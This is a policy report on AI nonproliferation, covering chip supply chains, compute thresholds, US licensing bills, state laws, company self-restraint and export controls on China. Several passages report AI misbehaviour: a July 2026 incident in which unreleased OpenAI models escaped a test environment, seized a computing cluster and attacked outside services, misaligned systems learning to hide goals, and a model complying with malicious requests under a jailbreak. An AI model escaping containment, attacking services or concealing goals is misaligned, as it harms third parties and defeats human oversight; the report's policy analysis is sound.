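# AI nonproliferation: regulating companies, restricting chips, and agreements between the United States and China

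## What AI nonproliferation is and what it tries to control

AI nonproliferation means policies that limit who can build, hold or use artificial intelligence with dangerous abilities. Its advocates worry most about abilities that would let a small group do harm that once required a state, such as engineering a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. The idea comes from nuclear policy, in which governments track enriched uranium, license exports of equipment and share reports of suspicious shipments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies it to AI in detail. The paper proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium, that developers guard their trained models against theft, and that AI companies check their customers and block dangerous requests.

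Uranium is a good comparison for only some of the ingredients of AI because of how developers make a model.

### How a model is made and run

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, which are random at the start. In training, the developer's software gives the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The software repeats this over a vast body of text, on tens of thousands of chips, for months. In further training, people or other programs grade whole answers. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file. To run the model, a computer loads that file and performs a long series of multiplications and additions on the user's question, producing the answer one fragment at a time.

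Both stages need processing power, which the field calls compute. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. They count chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures use theoretical peak speeds, and real performance can differ.

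AI companies use enough chips and electricity that it is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing capacity of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about seventeen times its capacity two years earlier. Those chips and their buildings drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI used about half of that year's compute for research and training and about half for answering users.

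### What can spread

Chips are the ingredient of AI most like uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and trained models: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and only a few firms make the chips. A chip in one building is also unavailable to everyone outside it, unlike a file.

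Model weights, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models cannot be recalled. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a release "irreversibly proliferated". Running a downloaded model still requires chips, but far fewer than training it did.

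Research methods spread even more easily, since someone may be able to explain a good idea in a conversation. They also matter for chip controls, because developers with a better training method can train an equally capable model with less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, concedes that research outside such a halt could eventually cancel the advantage of controlling the chips. It expects this to take a state with little compute many years.

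Few researchers can advance the most capable systems, and they take their methods with them when they move, so even a few can make a large difference to the country they move to. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore bar people and firms in member states from funding, hosting or teaching forbidden research anywhere in the world. But restrictions on people can also send skills abroad if they push out foreign researchers. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

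Paid access is the easiest to revoke. Customers send questions over the internet while the weights stay with the company, which can check identities, filter requests and close accounts. But a competitor can still transfer some of the original's abilities to its own model by training it on the answers, which developers call distillation. Customers can also rent chips instead of models, so a company in a country that cannot import the best hardware may still use it in someone else's data centre.

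### The chip supply chain

Most proposals lean on chips because so few firms stand between a design and a working data centre.

Nvidia, an American company, is the largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* attributes over 60% of all AI compute to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. China's main designer is Huawei, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

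**Fabrication.** Nvidia, Google and Amazon outsource the manufacturing of their processors, nearly all of it to TSMC in Taiwan. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking at 75%, compared with 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. Those figures cover all chips, including those for phones, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chips. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon. Packaging was the industry's tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

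**Lithography machines.** TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Sterling reported in the July 2026 Reuters article *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that China can neither make nor obtain them. A Chinese state-owned firm has started work on an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light, and it plans five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML shipped 131 of that type in 2025. China also has a prototype EUV machine, which Reuters describes as years from production.

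**Memory.** An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to feed it data fast enough. Three companies dominate the market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. Memory has become the scarcest and most expensive component, making up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Memory is also a weak point for China because American controls closed off Chinese purchases after December 2024. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

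**Data centres.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies like these. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI also counts compute by country instead of by owner, and finds that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

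The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, but no single government controls all of it. The United States dominates chip design and data centres but depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea for the steps in between. Chip controls therefore work only as long as those partners cooperate.

### What the restrictions are for

People who favour restricting AI may want any of three things, and they often argue for one in the language of another.

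One aim of AI nonproliferation is to prevent misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. Hendrycks and colleagues use "nonproliferation" only in this sense. They treat great-power rivalry separately, through a theory of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.

Another aim is to keep a lead over a rival, which in American debates nearly always means China. For this aim, ordinary commercial and military AI matters as much as anything a terrorist might want. But a big enough lead could concentrate power, giving a few people, companies or states control that others can no longer check. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian regime unshakable. The sole holder could also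 be a company or a faction within a democratic government.

The remaining aim is to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. The usual fear is misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a model and then find out how it behaves, rather than writing its goals line by line. Training that punishes bad behaviour may teach a system to hide a goal without removing it. MIRI believes that a superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction whoever built it. If MIRI is right, being ahead of rivals in AI development would offer no protection.

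These aims call for different policies on practical questions such as computer security at AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend enough security to keep model weights from well-funded terrorists and from insiders who want to publish them. They think that keeping out a superpower's intelligence services is implausible and that trying would do more harm than good. Their recommendation is sensible for someone worried about bioterrorism, but it gives up on keeping the weights from China, which is the main concern for someone who wants to stay ahead of it.

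*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, draws a useful distinction between policies that target the frontier and policies that target a fixed capability. The first kind applies to the most advanced systems, for example by limiting how many developers can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a leading model now requires. The second applies to any system with a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The frontier gets more expensive every year, while any fixed ability gets cheaper after it first appears, so regulators who target a fixed capability must watch a growing number of people. Export controls can affect who builds the largest clusters, but Toner says they are useless against somebody with eight chips in a basement. She also suspects that some advocates talk about terrorists because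 fear of an AI takeover sounds wacky, and that they lose credibility by doing so.

Stopping misuse is a fixed-capability problem, and keeping a lead is a frontier problem. Preventing loss of control is harder to classify. Toner sets it aside, saying only that she is less hopeful that society could adapt to it as it has to earlier technologies. For now it looks like a frontier problem, because only the largest projects come near the danger. But a halt like the one MIRI proposes would hold everyone below a fixed line, and that line would become easier to cross for as long as research and hardware improved. MIRI acknowledges this when it warns that delay makes an agreement harder to enforce. A long halt would therefore increasingly face the same difficulty that Toner sees in controlling misuse.

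### Rogue states and terrorist groups

Much of the debate concerns keeping AI from "rogue states", a policy label for heavily sanctioned governments, such as North Korea's, that others expect to break international rules. No treaty defines the term. Critics object that it describes a government's relations with Washington more than its conduct. The US State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but the next administration brought it back. Writers on AI use the term more broadly. MIRI, for example, applies it to countries that pursue superintelligence outside its proposed agreement, which could include a state under no sanctions.

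Terrorist groups raise a different problem from states such as North Korea. North Korea has territory, spies and money, including billions stolen through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It could try to buy chips through intermediaries and build a data centre, and it has things to lose if others retaliate. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, would have little reason to train a model. It would use an existing one, either by downloading the weights or by opening an account. Chip controls therefore mainly affect states, while rules about publishing weights and checking customers mainly affect terrorist groups. Hendrycks and colleagues call both "rogue actors", which obscures this difference.

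### The forms it can take

The proposals fall into four forms, according to who restricts whom.

| Form | Who is restricted | From what | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on companies | AI developers and their customers | Releasing or selling dangerous abilities without tests, safeguards or identity checks | The government of the country where the company operates |
| One bloc's export controls | Rival states and their firms, chiefly China | Advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines | The United States and its partners in the supply chain |
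| Joint US–China denial | Rogue states and terrorist groups | Chips and the weights of the most dangerous models | The United States and China, each policing its own firms and exports |
| Slowdown agreement | The leading states themselves, and any state that stays outside | Training and research beyond agreed limits, up to a full halt | All the member states, through mutual inspection and penalties |

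Export controls on China are already in force, but joint denial is still only a proposal, and no government has adopted MIRI's halt. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Presidents Trump and Xi ended a two-day summit in Washington in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement. American officials had, however, announced plans for a line for the two governments to talk during an AI incident.

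The forms can also be combined. MIRI's agreement would place export controls on countries that refuse to join and bind companies in countries that do. Hendrycks and colleagues want to combine chip controls with testing and legal liability for developers, and hope China will guard its own chips out of self-interest. Rules on companies are the only one of the four forms that needs no foreign partner, but a government acting alone can regulate only companies within its jurisdiction.

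## The case for limiting what companies may build and release

Dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most capable models, which very few companies make. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. While a new model's weights are still on its developer's servers, a government can test the model, delay its release or limit who may use it. Once a model with the same ability is free to download, controlling its use would require policing everyone who has a few chips. Supporters of domestic nonproliferation rules therefore argue for regulating developers, before dangerous abilities spread.

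Their best evidence is the restricted release of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but at first gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, report that Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used this early access to find and patch vulnerabilities. A few weeks' head start might have been enough for the defenders. But Mythos was an easy case, because software companies can patch code quickly. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to produce, so restrictions on a model that helped people make pathogens would have to last much longer to provide the same benefit.

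No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos back. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the government to set and enforce safety standards (ARI 2026). Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that unless the law requires disclosure, executives who learn that their company's next model has dangerous biological abilities may keep quiet, because telling officials might get the model banned.

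### Choosing which models to regulate

A threshold based on compute is the easiest to apply, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each fragment of training text. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion fragments, needs about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's law starts to apply.

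If a better training method then halved the compute needed, the next developer could build an equally capable model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fall outside the law. Distillation creates a similar loophole. A fixed compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find today's frontier developers, but it would do poorly at finding everyone who can build a given dangerous model a few years later.

Some laws also base coverage on a company's revenue. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that a federal draft from June 2026 covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. This threshold would exempt universities and young companies, but also a small company that built something dangerous.

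A capability threshold suits misuse better than a compute threshold does, because causing a given harm takes a fixed level of capability. But nobody can test a model before training it, and new abilities often emerge unexpectedly. By the time a model fails the test, its weights exist and someone could steal them. The two thresholds work best together, with regulators using compute to decide which developers must run tests and the test results to decide what those developers may do next.

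### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer submits a finished model, evaluators test it for dangerous abilities, and the regulator decides whether the company may release it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, has compared this to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The regulator can withhold approval of a dangerous model until defenders have prepared or the developer has improved its safeguards.

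A release requirement works only if the regulator has enough skilled people. In the United States, the regulator would probably be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement will have little force until CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that, with only about five labs to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year. In July 2026, Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged that neither the government nor outside testers were ready to do this work at scale.

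Approval could also depend on political favour. In early June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. The ban on Mythos followed the discovery of a vulnerability that, according to Anthropic, many openly available models shared. Anthropic and the administration had often clashed, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that passing such a review depended on good relations with officials at least as much as on safety.

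That is a serious objection to giving officials wide discretion, but a weaker one to a licensing law, because the government imposed the June ban without such a law. Published standards, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal would leave less room for favouritism than the improvised process did.

Critics also fear that licensing would protect the largest companies, which can best afford the lawyers and the tests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. More recent lobbying has sought looser rules than licensing. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's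 *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic called its proposals sensible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Large developers may therefore benefit from weak rules that block stricter ones, as well as from strict rules that keep competitors out.

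### Models that stay inside the company

A licence that applies only at release does not cover what a company does with a model beforehand. In July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment. They took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking containment rules in one of the main federal bills.

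Internal use of models matters more as AI companies automate their own research. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that they will fully automate AI research by 2028. A misaligned model could then help train its successor with little human checking. A company could also gain a great deal of power from a private model far stronger than anything the public can use. Slow approvals might make these risks worse, since a company waiting for a licence has a strong reason to use its best model internally.

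One answer is to place evaluators inside the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued that the law should require AI companies to admit independent monitors. These monitors could test a model before staff start using it and report an escape the company would prefer to keep private. They would still depend on the company for access, and they could miss abilities their tests did not cover.

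Evaluators alone would not slow research that was moving too fast for anyone to check. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP finds the word vague and proposes a narrower meaning, in which the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and how much of it is too much. If companies crossed that line, they would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the AI they already have. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does today.

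### Stolen weights, rented chips and open models

Limits on release accomplish little if a thief can copy the model. IFP wants the military, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and to test them in a government facility. Better security can stop outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing the weights, but it doesn't stop a competitor from distilling the model through a paid account. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that any company could keep out a superpower's spies.

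Identity checks on cloud customers cover people who rent chips instead of owning them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report large training runs that could produce a model useful for cyberattacks. These checks make it harder for a sanctioned government to train a model in an American data centre, but a front company may still pass them, and a provider in another country may not require them. They also would not catch someone running a small downloaded model, which uses too few chips to stand out.

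Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate. Since users can remove the safeguards, a regulator must judge an open model by what it could do without them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the bar for approving a powerful open model could become prohibitively high, and that officials without good tests may ban such releases. They want CAISI to develop tests for open models before a crisis. Even a well-designed American rule would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish weights that Americans can download.

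### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm that its models cause. It does not require officials to foresee each danger, and it covers internal use as well as released products. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as the part of a federal system that would put consequences behind the other duties, as long as companies cannot escape it just by following a checklist. It adds that lawmakers have yet to turn the principle into a workable standard.

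However, victims can sue only after the damage is done, and a pandemic could cost more than any company is worth. Victims may also struggle to prove which model a criminal used, especially if it was a modified copy of an open one. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is weakest against the catastrophes that most worry advocates of nonproliferation.

### Federal bills, state laws and the European Union

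Three bills in the US Congress, none of which has become law, combine these instruments in different ways. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest of these bills is the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of the June draft, the Great American AI Act, and its main sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increased with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that the July version let the government suspend a model's development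 as well as its deployment. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations for testing.

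The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

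The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. Even if it became law in January 2027, its main provisions would begin in July 2028, the year by which OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have automated their research.

| Measure | What triggers it | What the regulator may do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developing an advanced model; duties rise with the developer's size in the July version | Oversee independent evaluations and block dangerous models | Introduced in July, since revised; no formal Republican backer for the new version |
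| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Grant or refuse approval after independent tests | Introduced on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Using a frontier model internally or releasing it | Test inside companies, set binding standards, block models, limit the pace of development | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue | Fine companies that fail to publish safety frameworks or report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
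| New York RAISE Act | Being a frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue | Require incident reports within 72 hours; fine up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | Require yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Selling a general-purpose model in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate models, restrict sales, fine up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

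The state laws are mostly about disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, groups all three around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California also covers unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks they find in internal use. But a company that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it has largely complied. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required. These audits will at least give outsiders a chance to check companies' safety plans.

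Supporters of regulation disagree about whether federal law should override these rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single national law, saying that a patchwork is costly and confusing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The July FRONTIER Act limited the override to new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

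At the most restrictive end of the debate, a bill from Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues.

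The European Union already has some of the powers that Congress is debating, and can use them on American companies that want European customers. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU's rules have the same gap as a release licence, because they don't apply to models that are still being tested.

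### Restraint by the companies themselves

Companies can also limit themselves without a law. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

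The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and its competitors can carry on. The extra weeks may still improve Anthropic's security, but a pause by one company does very little to slow the field.

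OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that came next. If those probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three words, their product is 1/64. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, and dividing 1 by that gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For n words, the formula is (p₁ × p₂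 × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). Lower scores mean better prediction, so a limit would be a score that no company's model could go below without approved safeguards.

Perplexity is an attractive measure because it reduces a model's general ability to one number. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high grade. This can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could add abilities this way while keeping its model's perplexity steady, so Kaplan expects the rule to push companies towards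 more reinforcement learning. He also thinks the score is easy to game. A developer might, for example, make its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages while leaving its useful skills intact. Agreed limits may still be possible, but these objections suggest that they would also need tests of what models can do.

Agreements among competitors also carry a legal risk in the United States, where antitrust law forbids companies from jointly restricting what they sell. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, citing the leaders' public support for an AI slowdown as evidence of an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Courts generally require proof of an actual agreement, and similar public statements alone are not enough. The threat of a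 suit could still discourage companies from discussing specific limits.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A statutory limit would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law do not have to make a deal with each other.

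## The case for keeping chips and the lead with one bloc

Rules on American companies do little to restrain Chinese developers. People who see a Chinese lead in AI as the greater danger therefore want the United States and its allies to deny China the chips, chipmaking machines and trained models used to build advanced AI. Most of them want AI development to continue, with democracies in the lead.

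Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of this position. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) contrasts a "bipolar" world, in which both the United States and China have powerful models, with a "unipolar" one, in which only the United States and its allies do. He expects the outcome to depend mainly on whether China can get millions of chips. In the Wall Street Journal article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, write that AI will probably become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history".

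Their argument rests on four premises:

1. More compute produces more capable AI.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply of compute.
3. A lead buys time for safety work and leverage in negotiations.
4. The countries in the lead will use that time well.

### From chips to a lead

Toner's point that existing AI abilities get cheaper to reproduce while the frontier gets more expensive also matters for the first premise, because it means a country with few chips can match older abilities but still struggle to lead. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months.

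Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, Chinese developers relying on those methods alone would take 8 × log₂(11), or about 28 months, to make up the difference. This assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their largest models and that new methods reach China as soon as anyone finds them. That is slightly longer than the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure.

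The actual gap is much smaller. Anthropic puts it at several months or more, and Egan notes that DeepSeek released R1 little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, a model with similar performance. Anthropic blames the narrow gap on smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and distillation. It also argues that clever methods cannot replace chips for long, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce those methods. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

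Advocates concentrate on hardware because its supply chain is narrow. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

Amodei had warned for years about the dangers of an AI race, and ChinaTalk asked him how he could also support export controls. "The two things aren't really opposed," he replied, explaining that he worried about a race between equally matched countries. Anthropic's paper argues that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to skip safety tests, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. If the United States led by 12 to 24 months, China would not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030.

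The leading country also gets to use each new ability first. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic also fears that AI would remove a limit on authoritarian governments, which have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression.

Chinese developers also publish less about safety. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing office, found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

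IFP likewise wants to extend the American lead, to gain "more time and leverage" for managing automated AI research. The lead's effect on leverage is harder to predict than its effect on time. Anthropic expects a large American lead to make Beijing more willing to cooperate, but a country far behind could also suspect that any agreement was meant to keep it behind.

The weakest premise is that the time will be used well. A lead over China does not stop American companies from racing each other. A lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to let it shrink, and Anthropic's paper does not propose that. It recommends closing loopholes, stopping distillation and exporting American AI, and in its favourable scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, but only by weeks, and its competitors did not do the same. Anthropic also competes with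 Chinese developers for customers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a safety argument for them.

Critiques such as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* trace the controls to a belief that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. Anthropic rejects that belief and describes a contest with no end. Such a contest would require the controls to keep working indefinitely, which is a lot to expect when some chips already get past them.

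### How the American controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence, based mainly on the product, its destination and who will use it.

The main test for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The strictest category starts at 4,800, or lower for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

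BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Group D:5 contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Restrictions on AI chips depend on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore faces the same restrictions as its parent.

BIS also keeps a blacklist of companies, the Entity List, and selling them even many ordinary goods requires a licence. Because a listed company could avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary, BIS extended them in September 2025 to firms at least half owned by listed ones. The government suspended the change that November (Federal Register, 2025), and the suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026.

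An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies. Under a "presumption of denial", they almost always refuse. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each sale, so moving a product from presumption of denial to case-by-case review can open a market even though exporters still need a licence.

Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also control a foreign-made chip if its manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories depend on all three, so the rule covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Foreign firms comply largely because they need their American suppliers, and they will have less reason to comply if they find others.

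### From the 2022 controls to the current rule

The October 2022 controls covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed criterion and adopted the current performance limits, which covered both chips. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

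In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which Egan describes as capping exports of compute to most countries. The rule also controlled some model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

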